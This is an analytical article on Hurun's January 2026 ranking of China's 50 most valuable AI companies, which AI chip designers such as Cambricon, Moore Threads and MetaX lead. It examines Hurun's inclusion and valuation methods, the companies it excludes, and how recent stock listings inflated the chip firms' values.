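# The January 2026 Hurun ranking of China's AI companies and the lead of its chip firms

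## What the January 2026 ranking showed

The Hurun China Artificial Intelligence Enterprises Top 50 ranks, by value, Chinese companies whose main business is artificial intelligence (AI). The Hurun Research Institute, known for its lists of rich people, released the second edition on 19 January 2026. Companies that design AI chips took seven of the top ten places. Cambricon came first with a valuation of 630 billion yuan, roughly $90 billion. Moore Threads followed with 310 billion yuan and MetaX with 250 billion, according to Shen's *Hurun names China's top 50 AI firms*.

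Hurun labels its lists by the year they look back on, so the one released in January 2026 is labeled 2025 and the first one, released in January 2025, is labeled 2024.

Rupert Hoogewerf, a British accountant whose Chinese name is Hu Run, chairs Hurun and heads its research. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China's rich list* (2026) reports that the Hurun Research Institute has ranked the richest people in China every year since 1999. The October 2026 edition of that list had 1,529 names, and by Hoogewerf's count 160 of them make their money from AI. The institute also ranks start-ups, philanthropists and former employees of Procter & Gamble. Its AI list ranks companies by what investors would pay for them, so a company with mediocre products can still rank high.

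Hurun values listed companies at their market capitalisation (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) and estimates the value of the rest. It ranks only specialists, which leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the AI laboratory DeepSeek.

### AI chips, foundries and export restrictions

An AI model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until its output improves, and running it means using them to process a user's input. Both require a huge amount of multiplication and addition, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another's results. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, can therefore do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, where every dot on the screen needs its own small calculation, and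 AI researchers later found that the same design suited their models.

An AI chip is a processor made to train or run AI models. Some AI chips are GPUs. Others, including Cambricon's, leave out the graphics functions and do only the arithmetic that AI needs. The most expensive AI chips sit in data-centre servers, where thousands of them work on one job. The American company Nvidia leads the world in these data-centre chips. Hurun uses the term more broadly, and its chip firms include suppliers of chips for cars and household devices, as well as a company that licenses chip designs.

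Most AI chip companies design their chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in Shanghai, to manufacture them. Chinese designers are especially dependent on one foundry. 虎嗅网's *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes SMIC as in effect the only foundry in the country that can mass-produce AI chips at 7 nanometres. That figure is the label of a manufacturing generation (smaller numbers mean finer circuits), and the main Chinese AI chips need it. A designer with no share of SMIC's output therefore has few chips to deliver, even if it has plenty of orders.

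US export restrictions require a licence to send advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The restrictions on chips help Chinese chip designers by keeping Nvidia's best products from Chinese buyers, who then have a reason to look for a local supplier, but the restrictions on tools and foundry services make the designers' own chips harder to manufacture. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* reports that Hoogewerf attributed the chip firms' showing partly to the restrictions.

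### The top ten

| Rank | Company | Main business | Valuation (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cambricon | Data-centre AI chips | 630 |
| 2 | Moore Threads | GPUs for AI and graphics | 310 |
| 3 | MetaX | GPUs, mainly for data centres | 250 |
| 4 | iFlytek | Speech recognition | 130 |
| 5 | Horizon Robotics | Chips and software for assisted driving | 120 |
| 6 | MiniMax | AI models | 73–100 |
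| 7 | SenseTime | Computer vision and AI models | 73–100 |
| 8 | Rockchip | Chips for household and industrial devices | 73–100 |
| 9 | Biren Technology | GPUs for data centres | 73–100 |
| 10 | VeriSilicon | Licensed chip designs and design services | about 73 |

The companies ranked sixth to tenth were valued between 73 billion and 100 billion yuan, but their exact valuations and order are uncertain. Digitimes' *China's AI industry reshapes as GPUs rise to be core strategic asset* gives the lower figure as the threshold for the top ten and reports that five companies exceeded the higher one. The table's order follows Cheng (2026), whose *Chipmakers driving AI boom* lists MiniMax, SenseTime, Rockchip and Biren in that sequence after the top five but does not say that the sequence is Hurun's. Cheng omits VeriSilicon, which Hurun put in the top ten according to China Speakers Bureau's *Rupert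 Hoogewerf*, so tenth place is its most likely position. The order deserves little weight, since the five companies were within 27 billion yuan of one another and a modest move in share prices could have changed it.

MiniMax's place in the ranking depends on the valuation date. Hurun used closing prices from 9 January 2026, which 环球网's *AI企业扎堆上市,商业化落地开启“加速度* (2026) records as the company's first day of trading in Hong Kong. A week earlier, Hurun would have had to estimate MiniMax's value.

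### The seven chip firms

Cambricon grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two brothers who worked there, Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi, proposed an AI chip at an internal meeting in late 2010. A team of 20 had a prototype by 2015, and the founders set up the company with the institute's investment arm in 2016, according to 虎嗅网's *41岁，他登顶江西首富* (2026), a profile of Chen Tianshi, who runs it. Its processor first reached a mass market in 2017, inside Huawei's Kirin 970 phone chip. Cambricon now sells chips, accelerator cards (circuit boards that plug into a server) and complete systems, with the software to run them. According to the profile, the company began to recover from years of losses in 2024 with a 7-nanometre chip, the Siyuan 590. ByteDance has since become a core customer.

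Moore Threads, a Beijing company founded in 2020, sells what it calls full-function GPUs, which handle graphics as well as AI. The Chinese press often calls it "China's Nvidia". Its flagship is the MTT S5000, which it also sells in Kuae clusters, large groups of linked servers that work as one machine. Chi (2026), in *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, lists deployments in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou. In August 2026, 虎嗅网 judged that Moore Threads still lacked a large core customer like the one Cambricon has in ByteDance.

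MetaX is the same age and comes from Shanghai, where engineers who had worked at the American chipmaker AMD built its product lines. By the time of the ranking, it had delivered more than 28,000 C500-series chips and had outstanding orders worth 1.43 billion yuan, Shen reports. TechNode counts it among the first Chinese companies to produce high-end GPUs entirely in China.

The other Shanghai GPU designer in the top ten, Biren Technology, started in 2019. Its customers include AI data centres and telecoms companies.

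The remaining three are in somewhat different businesses. Horizon Robotics, founded in 2015, supplies carmakers with chips and software for assisted driving. Rockchip, founded in 2001, designs processors for devices such as tablets, smart speakers and cameras, and sells them to the device makers. VeriSilicon, also founded in 2001, licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry to other chip companies and designs chips to order for them, but sells no AI chips under its own name. Hurun had not counted it as an AI company a year earlier.

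So only Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren focus mainly on data-centre AI chips, the market that Nvidia leads and the US rules target. The headline figure of seven chip firms therefore somewhat overstates the number of Chinese rivals to Nvidia. The distinction matters less by value, because those four account for about four-fifths of the seven firms' combined worth.

### Changes since the January 2025 list

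Cambricon, a chip firm, also led the first edition, and the major changes in January 2026 were lower in the ranking. The figures for the earlier list come from Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site, and from Longgang Media Convergence Group's *2024 Hurun China Artificial Intelligence Enterprises Top 50 Publicized* (2025).

| | January 2025 list | January 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of share prices | 18 December 2024 | 9 January 2026 |
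| First place (billion yuan) | Cambricon, 238 | Cambricon, 630 |
| Second place | iFlytek, 116 | Moore Threads, 310 |
| Third place | SenseTime, 50 | MetaX, 250 |
| Mark for the top ten | 22 | 73 |
| Mark for the top 50 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Average valuation | about 22.5 | 54 |
| Companies not on a stock exchange | 27 | 21 |
| Computing hardware companies | 5 | 14 |
| Data analysis | 7 | 9 |
| Content generation | 8 | 8 |
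| Computer vision | 13 | 8 |
| Autonomous driving | 11 | 8 |
| Speech recognition | 6 | 3 |

(The earlier average is the later one divided by 2.4, the multiple that Shen gives. The nine data analysis companies are what remains of the 50 after the other categories. That fits a company release carried by Deep News' *MININGLAMP-W (2718.HK) Reappears*, which calls data analysis the second-largest group.)

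None of the companies that lost places fell in value. iFlytek's value rose 12%, from 116 to 130 billion yuan, but it dropped from second to fourth. SenseTime gained at least 46% and still fell out of the top three. Pony.ai and WeRide, two developers of self-driving taxis that had been fifth and sixth, left the top ten. A gain of 46% would probably have held a place in an ordinary year, but in this ranking the value needed to make the top ten more than tripled.

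Moore Threads and MetaX account for much of this. Neither was among the first six on the January 2025 list, when the third-ranked company was worth only 50 billion yuan, so neither can have been worth more than that. In just under 13 months, Moore Threads' value grew at least sixfold and MetaX's at least fivefold. Cambricon's value grew by a smaller proportion, 165%, from a much higher starting point.

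Values also rose more at the top of the list than at the bottom. The fiftieth company on the January 2026 list was worth 58% more than the fiftieth a year before, while the average value rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and the cutoff for the top ten to 3.3 times. Most of the added value was in companies that were already large or became large during the year. The rise in the average does not show how much any given company gained, because the two lists have different members.

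Ten of the 18 newcomers have chip-related businesses. Hoogewerf highlighted the "four Shanghai GPU dragons", a group that includes MetaX and Biren. He divided the newcomers into companies that had grown past the entry mark, such as the model developer StepFun, and companies that had moved into AI from another business, such as VeriSilicon. The increase from five hardware companies to 14 is therefore partly due to classification as well as growth. For example, Horizon Robotics, now one of the seven chip firms in the top ten, was grouped with the autonomous driving companies in accounts of the first list.

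Computer vision fell the most, from 13 companies to eight. It had been the largest group on the first list, and several of the older Chinese AI companies began with image recognition. Content generation, the category of most model developers, stayed at eight. That is a little surprising, because Chinese models had a very good year. Hurun's report cites data from an outside platform on which Chinese open-source models (those anyone may download and run) had 1.2% of usage at the end of 2024 and at times nearly 30% since then, according to Xinhua. Investors evidently valued the companies that supply computing power more highly than most of those whose models use it, at least in early January.

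Shanghai rose from nine companies to 14, while Beijing slipped from 20 to 19, Shenzhen fell from eight to six, and Guangzhou stayed at four. Beijing Evening News' *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026) places 16 of Beijing's 19 companies in Haidian District.

### How much of the value the leaders hold

The 50 companies on the list are worth 2,700 billion yuan in total, an average of 54 billion yuan each. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX account for 1,190 billion yuan, or 44% of the total, and Cambricon alone accounts for 23%. The top ten hold 67% to 71%, depending on where the companies in sixth to ninth place fall within their valuation band. The other 40 companies average only 20 to 22 billion yuan each, about a thirtieth of Cambricon's valuation. The seven chip firms in the top ten make up 14% of the companies on the list and 57% to 60% of its total value.

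The same sum for the January 2025 list gives about 1,125 billion yuan, of which the top three held 404 billion, or 36%. The top three's share has since grown, mostly because of the companies in second and third place. iFlytek and SenseTime together had 15% of the total in 2025, while Moore Threads and MetaX now have 21%. Cambricon's share rose only from 21% to 23%.

Three chip companies accounted for more than half of the 1,575 billion yuan increase in the total value of the list's 50 places. Cambricon added 392 billion, and Moore Threads and MetaX together added at least 460 billion, or as much as 560 billion if neither was on the first list. By Hurun's own measure, its claim that chip firms lead is hard to dispute. Rockchip and VeriSilicon may not belong on an AI list, but without them five of the top eight companies would still be chip firms.

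Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, by far the most valuable companies in Hurun's ranking, hope to replace Nvidia's products. Their combined value of about $172 billion was roughly 4% of Nvidia's market capitalisation, Cheng reports. That implies a figure for Nvidia of some 30,000 billion yuan, about 11 times the value of all 50 companies on the list. These figures compare the companies' stock market values, not how many chips they sell or how fast those chips are.

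Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences whom Cheng quotes, expects the gap in computing to narrow substantially within five years and China's share of the world's computing power to grow, but he gives no figures. To reach Nvidia's January 2026 market value in five years, the three firms would have to grow 25-fold, or about 90% a year. Cambricon's market value grew faster than that between the two lists, but it has not sustained that pace for five years.

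## How Hurun chose and valued the companies

Hurun first decides which companies count as AI specialists and then ranks them by value. It needs little judgment to value the companies at the top of the list, because they all have share prices, but much more to decide which companies qualify. The chip firms' seven places in the top ten partly depend on that decision.

The Hurun Research Institute's English website has no release for the AI ranking of 19 January 2026, though it has one for a start-up ranking dated the next day. News reports are therefore the main record of the rules, and they agree closely. The institute did post a short English summary for the first edition, which describes the list as a ranking of "the fifty most valuable specialist AI businesses in China".

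Hurun released that first edition in association with Beijing E-Town, a state-run development zone in the south-east of the capital. It also presented the January 2026 list there, according to Beijing Evening News. Development zones try to attract technology companies, so the partnership is a reason for some caution, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism. All but three of Beijing's ranked companies are in Haidian, on the other side of the city, so at most three can be in E-Town.

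### The core-business test

To qualify, a Chinese company must have its core business in AI computing power or AI algorithms. Computing power means the chips and other hardware that models run on. Algorithms cover nearly everything else on the list, from language models to speech recognition and self-driving software. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications would not qualify.

In a release that Deep News carried for Mininglamp, a data analysis company on the list, Hoogewerf acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of an AI company and that his researchers have to study candidates one by one. By his count, more than 1,200 companies with shares in mainland China, Hong Kong or the United States have some association with AI, but only 31 have AI as their real core business and are worth more than 9.5 billion yuan. Because he combined the two conditions, it is unclear how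 many of the others failed on their business and how many were too small.

The figure of 31 listed companies does not quite match the ranking. Shen and Digitimes both report that 21 of the 50 companies are unlisted, which leaves 29. Hurun may have caused this minor discrepancy by counting companies with shares in two markets twice, or by taking the two numbers on different days while several AI companies were going public.

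A more serious gap in the rules is that Hoogewerf's remarks include no minimum share of revenue that a company must earn from AI. This does not affect Cambricon, which sells little besides AI chips, but whether a company with several lines of business qualifies depends on what Hurun's researchers count as AI.

### Market prices and estimates

Hurun's value for a listed company is its market capitalisation at the close on 9 January 2026. Some reports, including TechNode's *China AI chipmaker Cambricon tops Hurun 2025 AI ranking* (2026), call this figure "enterprise value". In finance, that term means market capitalisation plus debt minus cash, which is roughly the cost of buying the whole business and paying off its lenders, less the cash it holds. A company with a market capitalisation of 100 billion yuan, debts of 5 billion and cash of 15 billion has an enterprise value of 90 billion, but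 Hurun would record 100 billion.

The confusion over "enterprise value" probably comes from translation. Laoyaoba's Chinese report on the first edition uses the phrase 企业价值, which can mean either enterprise value or a company's value. Hurun's English summary of another ranking, the Global 1000, defines value as market capitalisation for listed companies and valuations for the rest, with no adjustment for debt or cash. The difference matters most for companies that have recently sold shares and still hold the proceeds, because Hurun's figure includes that cash.

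Hurun estimates the value of unlisted companies from comparable listed companies or from the latest funding round. To use comparable companies, an analyst typically takes a ratio such as price-to-sales (a company's valuation divided by one year's revenue) from a listed company in the same business. If the listed company is worth 50 times its revenue, an unlisted rival with revenue of 400 million yuan is valued at 20 billion yuan. Hurun does not specify a ratio in its published rule. A funding round gives a value more directly. Investors who pay 1 billion yuan for 5% of a company value the whole company at 20 billion yuan.

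Neither method is very reliable. Comparisons with listed companies carry over any overpricing in the stock market, so a jump in Cambricon's shares can raise the estimate for an unlisted chip designer whose business has not changed. Valuations from funding rounds go out of date. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was outside the top ten in January 2026, so Hurun must have valued it at no more than about 73 billion yuan. By June, Hurun valued it at 136 billion yuan in its index of unicorns (unlisted start-ups worth at least $1 billion), according to 中山网's *人工智能是亮点！胡润全球独角兽榜前三均聚焦AI赛道* (2026). That would have placed it fourth in January. The unicorn index has a cut-off date of 1 January 2026, but Hurun updates it for major changes up to publication, so the higher figure probably reflects later news.

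Every company in the top ten was listed on a stock exchange by 9 January, so their valuations are market prices that anyone can check. An error in Hurun's estimates for unlisted companies could have affected the top ten only by keeping one of those companies out.

The estimates are a bigger problem when comparing the two editions. Moore Threads and MetaX went public only weeks before the January 2026 list, so their new values are market prices, while any value Hurun gave them a year earlier was an estimate. Some of their enormous gain may come from replacing a price that a few professional investors negotiated privately with one set by public trading. Cambricon has been publicly traded since 2020, so its 165% rise is a better measure of how investors' opinion of Chinese AI chips changed over the year.

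### The companies left out

According to Xinhua, Hurun excluded companies whose main business is not AI, such as ByteDance, and robotics companies, such as UBTECH. It also left out DeepSeek, which Xinhua describes as focused on fundamental AI research.

ByteDance is the easiest of these exclusions to defend. Hurun valued it at 3,300 billion yuan in June 2026, well above the combined 2,700 billion of all 50 companies on the January list. Most of that value comes from a business built on video and news apps, and the AI part has no share price of its own. An AI ranking with ByteDance at the top would mainly reflect the value of TikTok and its Chinese sister app.

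Leaving out DeepSeek makes less sense. Algorithms are one of the two businesses that qualify a company for the list, and DeepSeek is known mainly for them. Moonshot AI and StepFun, which also develop language models, are both on it. The only reason Xinhua gives is DeepSeek's focus on research, though perhaps Hurun had no funding round or revenue figures from which to estimate the company's value in January. In its June index, Hurun valued DeepSeek at 340 billion yuan, or $50 billion, which made it the 12th most valuable unicorn in the world, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10*. At that value, DeepSeek would have come second in January, ahead of Moore Threads.

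Hurun has excluded robotics since the first edition. Longgang Media Convergence Group reports that Hurun then limited the list to "disembodied" AI and left out embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. This distinction is odd, because both editions include developers of self-driving taxis, which are machines controlled by AI. Hurun's unicorn index treats robotics as a separate industry, with 32 Chinese companies. The index also separates semiconductors from AI. On a strict reading of that division, a company that designs AI chips would belong in a ranking of chip companies instead. Hurun's choice to include chip designers is reasonable, since AI depends on their products, but its headline follows from that choice.

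Huawei and Tencent are missing for much the same reason as ByteDance. When the first edition came out, Hoogewerf explained that it concentrated on specialists and named all three as strong companies with a broader business. He pointed out that each had its own AI model and a stronger base of money, staff and technology than the ranked companies, Laoyaoba reports. He mentioned Huawei for its Pangu model, but its Ascend AI chips, which compete directly with Cambricon's, matter more to a ranking led by chip firms. Without Huawei, the list can't be used to identify the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips, only the most valuable specialist chip designers.

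It is less clear how Hurun treated three other chip suppliers. T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to Baidu. Hygon, which trades in Shanghai, designs general-purpose server processors as well as AI chips. None of them is in the top ten, and the reports by Xinhua, Shen and Digitimes do not mention them. T-Head is most likely absent because its value is already part of Alibaba's share price. The same may apply to Kunlunxin, but either company could also hold one of the lower places, which these reports do not list in full.

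Hygon's absence matters more because the company has its own market capitalisation. A value above about 73 billion yuan on 9 January would have put it in the top ten, and one above 310 billion would have put it ahead of Moore Threads. The most likely explanation for its absence is that Hurun regards general-purpose processors as Hygon's core business. If so, Hurun was stricter with Hygon than with VeriSilicon.

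### The cases of VeriSilicon and Horizon Robotics

China Speakers Bureau reproduces Hoogewerf's evidence that VeriSilicon had turned from "non-AI" to "AI". In the first three quarters of 2025, three types of processor design, all of which he classed as AI chips, accounted for 70% of the company's revenue from its core licensing business. Work related to AI computing power made up about 73% of its revenue from designing chips for customers.

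Hoogewerf's 70% is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines GPUs, NPUs and VPUs without showing how much came from NPUs. An NPU (neural processing unit) is a circuit made specifically for AI calculations. A GPU may run AI models or just draw a smartwatch's display. A VPU, in VeriSilicon's usage, is a video processor, which a camera or television needs whether or not it has any AI. VeriSilicon's annual report (芯原股份, 2026) lists the three as separate product lines, alongside designs for signal processing, camera images and displays.

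Licensing is also a fairly small part of the business. VeriSilicon received 671 million yuan in licence fees and 111 million in royalties in 2025, according to Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site. Together these were about a quarter of its preliminary revenue of 3.15 billion yuan for the year. The 73% applies only to design work, and neither percentage covers revenue from managing the manufacture of customers' chips. So the two figures do not show that AI provides most of VeriSilicon's revenue, although it may well do so.

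The design work is the better argument for including VeriSilicon. If customers pay it mostly for help with AI chips, its business depends on AI. But it is still a supplier to chip companies and has no chip brand of its own, according to its draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's website for company filings.

Judging by the quantities, the company's AI designs go mainly into consumer devices rather than data centres. Another of its filings, 芯原 (2026), records that customers had used its NPU designs in more than 140 kinds of chip and shipped nearly 200 million of those chips. The uses range from servers and cars to phones, household devices and wearables. MetaX, by comparison, had delivered about 28,000 of its main data-centre chips. A total of nearly 200 million is plausible only if most of the chips are small and cheap.

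Horizon Robotics moved from autonomous driving to AI chips without any comparable explanation. The change apparently applied to Hurun's formal categories as well as to press accounts. Cheng names Pony.ai as the leader in autonomous driving even though it was worth less than Horizon, so Horizon must by then have been in another category.

Either label is defensible, because Horizon sells carmakers both a chip and the driving software that runs on it. But the new classification makes Hurun's counts of chip firms harder to compare over time. The count rose from five to 14, and at least two of the additions, Horizon and VeriSilicon, were included because they were classified differently. Without them the total would have been 12, still more than double the earlier count.

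Relabelling may account for more of the increase than these two cases show. Hoogewerf spoke of companies "such as" VeriSilicon, which suggests there were others. The five hardware companies from the first edition, the ten chip-related newcomers and Horizon make 16, two more than Hurun's total, so either two of the original five have left the category or Hurun put some of the newcomers in another category.

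Hurun may have overlooked MetaX in the first edition of the list. Hoogewerf's remarks imply that the company was new to the list. But it was already a Hurun unicorn before it went public, which means it was worth at least 7 billion yuan, and the cutoff a year earlier was only 6 billion. Alternatively, its value may have passed the cutoff during 2025. If Hurun did overlook it, part of the chip sector's apparent growth is a correction to the earlier list.

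### The top ten under different rules

The effect of these choices on the headline figure is easy to estimate. A company that joins the top ten pushes out the one in tenth place, and if a company leaves, the one in 11th place moves up. Most of the results below are ranges because the exact order of the companies from sixth to tenth is uncertain, as is the identity of the 11th.

| Change to Hurun's choices | AI chip firms in the top ten |
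| --- | --- |
| None | 7 |
| Add Hygon, if worth more than about 73 billion yuan | 7 or 8 |
| Add ByteDance and DeepSeek at their June 2026 values | 5 to 7 |
| Treat Horizon and VeriSilicon as in January 2025 | 5 or 6 |
| Count only firms that mainly sell data-centre AI chips | 4 |

Adding Hygon would not weaken Hurun's claim, whatever Hygon's share price. Hygon would most likely replace another chip firm, VeriSilicon, which probably came tenth. If Hygon was worth more than 250 billion yuan, it would also have pushed MetaX out of the top three, but the number of chip firms there would have stayed the same.

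Adding ByteDance and DeepSeek would change the ranking more. They and Cambricon would take the top three places, moving Moore Threads and MetaX down to fourth and fifth. This comparison is inexact because it mixes June and January values, but ByteDance's value is more than five times Cambricon's, so the difference in dates does not affect their order. DeepSeek's value is only about 10% higher than Moore Threads', and a January valuation could easily have put it lower.

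Only Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren remain in the last row. Four out of ten is no longer a majority, but they still include the three most valuable companies on the list.

Four is the better number when considering export restrictions, because a Chinese company gains most directly from the US rules if it sells a substitute for Nvidia's data-centre chips. A maker of chips for tablets and smart speakers has little to gain from Nvidia's absence. VeriSilicon is an intermediate case, because some of its customers may be designing data-centre chips, but it would benefit only through their orders. Seven is a fair answer to the broader question of how many of the leading companies design chips that run AI.

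### Rankings that do not use market value

Other rankings of AI companies use different criteria, and chip firms are less prominent in them. On 17 May 2026, Forbes China and a partner, First Momentum, released the third edition of their selection of 50 Chinese AI companies, according to Hmedium's *Forbes China Unveils the 2026 AI TOP 50* (2026). The judges considered commercial results and how widely an industry had adopted a company's products, according to 陈 and 范's *侃财邦｜2026福布斯中国AI企业50强揭晓，湖南2家上榜* (2026). The selection includes Cambricon, DeepSeek and robotics companies. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 Forbes China AI Tech Enterprise Top 50 Selection* (2026) also lists Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business. Selecting the part of a large group that sells AI is another way to handle such groups in a ranking.

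陈 and 范 put robotics and large models together at 28.2% of the Forbes China selection. AI chips appear only in a remainder of 33.1%, along with education, transport, manufacturing and other fields. These percentages are rough at best. 陈 and 范 also give 25 companies in three other fields as 29.4% of the total, which would imply a list of about 85 companies, and they count 15 from Beijing where the city government counts 21. Chip firms are still fairly clearly a minority.

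In March 2026, the Chinese research institute 八月瓜 (Bayuegua) published a patent-based index of 100 AI companies worldwide. It assessed them on 20 indicators in four groups: innovation output, the quality and value of that innovation, operations and commercialisation, and finance and global reach. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能企业科技创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that 51 of the companies are Chinese and 37 American. Unlike Hurun, the institute includes large groups with many businesses, in a class of ten that includes Samsung and Huawei. The hardware class has 20 companies, including Nvidia, Cambricon and the server maker Inspur. The largest class has 40 companies that apply AI in particular industries.

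Hardware companies make up 20% of the patent-based index and 28% of Hurun's list. That gap is not huge, given how differently the two institutes chose their companies. Chip firms stand out on Hurun's list mainly because they hold its highest places, which depend on share prices on a single day.

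## Stock-market listings and share prices, December 2025 to December 2026

Hurun valued the companies as of 9 January 2026. Four of the top ten (Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and MiniMax) had no public share price before 5 December 2025. By the valuation date, investors had been trading Cambricon for more than five years, but Moore Threads for only five weeks and MiniMax for one day.

### What a market capitalisation measures

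A company's market capitalisation is its latest share price multiplied by its total number of shares, most of which are not traded on a given day. Cambricon's shares rose 5.55% in the first half-hour of trading on 18 November 2026, which took its market capitalisation to 600.6 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪市值突破6000亿元* (2026). The rise added about 32 billion yuan, although buyers had spent only 3.4 billion yuan on the shares that morning. The buyers paid other shareholders, not Cambricon.

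The figure is a good measure of what investors will pay for a small stake on a given day, but a less reliable guide to what the whole company would sell for. A shareholder who tried to sell a tenth of Cambricon in one morning would push the price down, and a buyer of the whole company would probably have to offer more than the market price.

New listings are harder still, because most of the shareholders are not yet allowed to sell. Founders and early investors usually agree to keep their shares for a year or more, a promise known as a lock-up. When Moore Threads (摩尔线程) listed, only 29.4 million of its 470 million shares, or 6.25%, could be traded, according to its listing document, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025). For MetaX (沐曦股份) the proportion was even smaller, 4.53%, according to its own *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025). Both companies warned investors about the small number of tradable shares.

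With so few shares for sale, the keenest buyers set the price. Early investors who think it is far too high can't help bring it down by selling until the lock-up ends. At Hurun's valuations, the tradable shares of Moore Threads were worth about 19 billion yuan and those of MetaX about 11 billion. Trading in roughly 31 billion yuan of shares therefore determined a combined valuation of 560 billion.

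### Six listings in five weeks

| Company | Main business | First day of trading | Money raised ($ million) | First-day rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore Threads | GPUs | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 1,130 | 425% |
| MetaX | GPUs | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | about 590 | 693% |
| Biren | GPUs | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | at least 700 | 76% |
| Zhipu | AI models | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | 558 | about 14% |
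| Iluvatar CoreX | GPUs | Hong Kong, week to 9 January 2026 | about 470 | 20% by the end of the week |
| MiniMax | AI models | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | 619 | 109% |

The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Moore Threads' listing application on 30 June 2025, and the listing committee of the STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies, approved it 88 days later, according to *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* (Niu, 2025). Cheng calls this the fastest approval in the STAR Market's history, but a Chinese newspaper article, *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), calls it only the fastest of 2025. Registration with the national securities regulator followed, bringing the total to 122 days.

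If Moore Threads' listing had taken six weeks longer, the company would still have been unlisted on 9 January, and Hurun would have had to estimate its value. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that Beijing had stepped up approvals of chip listings as part of its push for technological self-sufficiency. The government therefore had some influence over which chip firms had a market price when Hurun made its list.

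Moore Threads sold 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each. Small investors applied for about 2,750 times as many shares as they could get, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025). On the first day of trading, the shares opened at 650 yuan and closed at 600.50, according to Xinhua's *Chinese GPU developer sees stock price surge on market debut* (2025). Bloomberg Law describes the first-day rise as the biggest for a major listing since China's 2019 reforms. The closing price valued the company at 282 billion yuan, based on figures in KrASIA's *Moore Threads makes record IPO debut*.

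MetaX's shares rose even more on their first day of trading, twelve days later. The company had raised about 4.2 billion yuan by selling them at 104.66 yuan each, according to 环球网's *沐曦股份上市在即,能否复刻摩尔线程“肉签”神话?*. They closed at 829.90 yuan, which valued MetaX at 332 billion yuan. By Hurun's date, its value had fallen by a quarter.

Such jumps are partly a feature of Shanghai and Shenzhen listings in general. Of the 104 companies that had listed on the mainland in 2025 by 23 December, none had fallen below its offer price, and the shares of 60 had more than tripled on their first day, according to *4只新股集体破发 港股打新不再包赢* (2025). Offer prices were evidently well below what buyers would pay, whatever the industry. The first-day results of Moore Threads and MetaX were extreme even by that standard, but enthusiasm for AI chips does not explain the whole rise.

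First-day gains are usually much smaller in Hong Kong. Large listings there between 2020 and 2025 rose by a weighted average of nearly 23% on their first day, according to Fortune (2026), so Biren's 76% gain was also exceptional. LexisNexis' *China AI chipmaker Biren soars over 100% on Hong Kong debut* (2026) reports that Biren sold its shares at HK$19.60 and that they reached HK$42.88 during the day.

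Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese GPU designer, and Zhipu, a model developer, had smaller early gains. By the end of the first week, they had risen 20% and 37% respectively, according to Renaissance Capital's *International IPO Weekly Winners & Losers* (2026). Most of Zhipu's gain came on its second day, when it rose 20.6%, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). These figures imply a first-day gain of about 14%.

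### How the listings changed the ranking

Moore Threads shows most clearly how much the ranking depends on the share price used. The table lists the company's values at four share prices, based on its 470 million shares, and compares them with Hurun's values for the other companies.

| Price used | Yuan per share | Value (billion yuan) | Rank on the January 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | 114.28 | 54 | 10th to 21st |
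| A broker's target price, December 2025 | 182 | 86 | 5th to 9th |
| First close, 5 December 2025 | 600.50 | 282 | 2nd |
| Hurun's date, 9 January 2026 | about 660 | 310 | 2nd |

(The first row is a range because the values of most companies outside the top ten are uncertain. They averaged at most 22 billion yuan, and none was worth less than 9.5 billion, so no more than 11 of them can have been worth more than 54 billion.)

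The target price, which RTHK gives as 182 yuan, came from Sinolink Securities, a Chinese brokerage that recommended buying the shares. Target prices are usually forecasts for the coming year. The shares closed at more than three times Sinolink's target on their first day of trading. At the target price, the company would have ranked in the middle of Hurun's top ten at best.

The offer price was probably too low, like most mainland offer prices in 2025, but it was not obviously cheap by ordinary standards. It valued Moore Threads at 122.5 times its 2024 revenue, which 摩尔线程 compares with an average of 111 for six other chip companies. That average is high mainly because of Cambricon, at 478 times revenue. The other five, which include Nvidia and AMD, average only 38.

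Moore Threads and MetaX were worth a combined 96 billion yuan at their offer prices and 560 billion on Hurun's date. The 464 billion yuan difference equals about 29% of the increase in the total value of Hurun's 50 places since the January 2025 list, and it arose in five weeks of trading in a small fraction of the two companies' shares. Cambricon's value did not depend on trading in such a small fraction of its shares, since even a three-year lock-up from its 2020 listing would have ended in 2023.

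The exact date also mattered. 环球网 reports that Moore Threads was worth more than 380 billion yuan on 12 December and more than 440 billion at its peak. By 9 January it had fallen about 30% from that peak. It would have ranked second on Hurun's list at any of these values. But it led MetaX by only 60 billion yuan in January, and both companies' values had moved by more than that within weeks.

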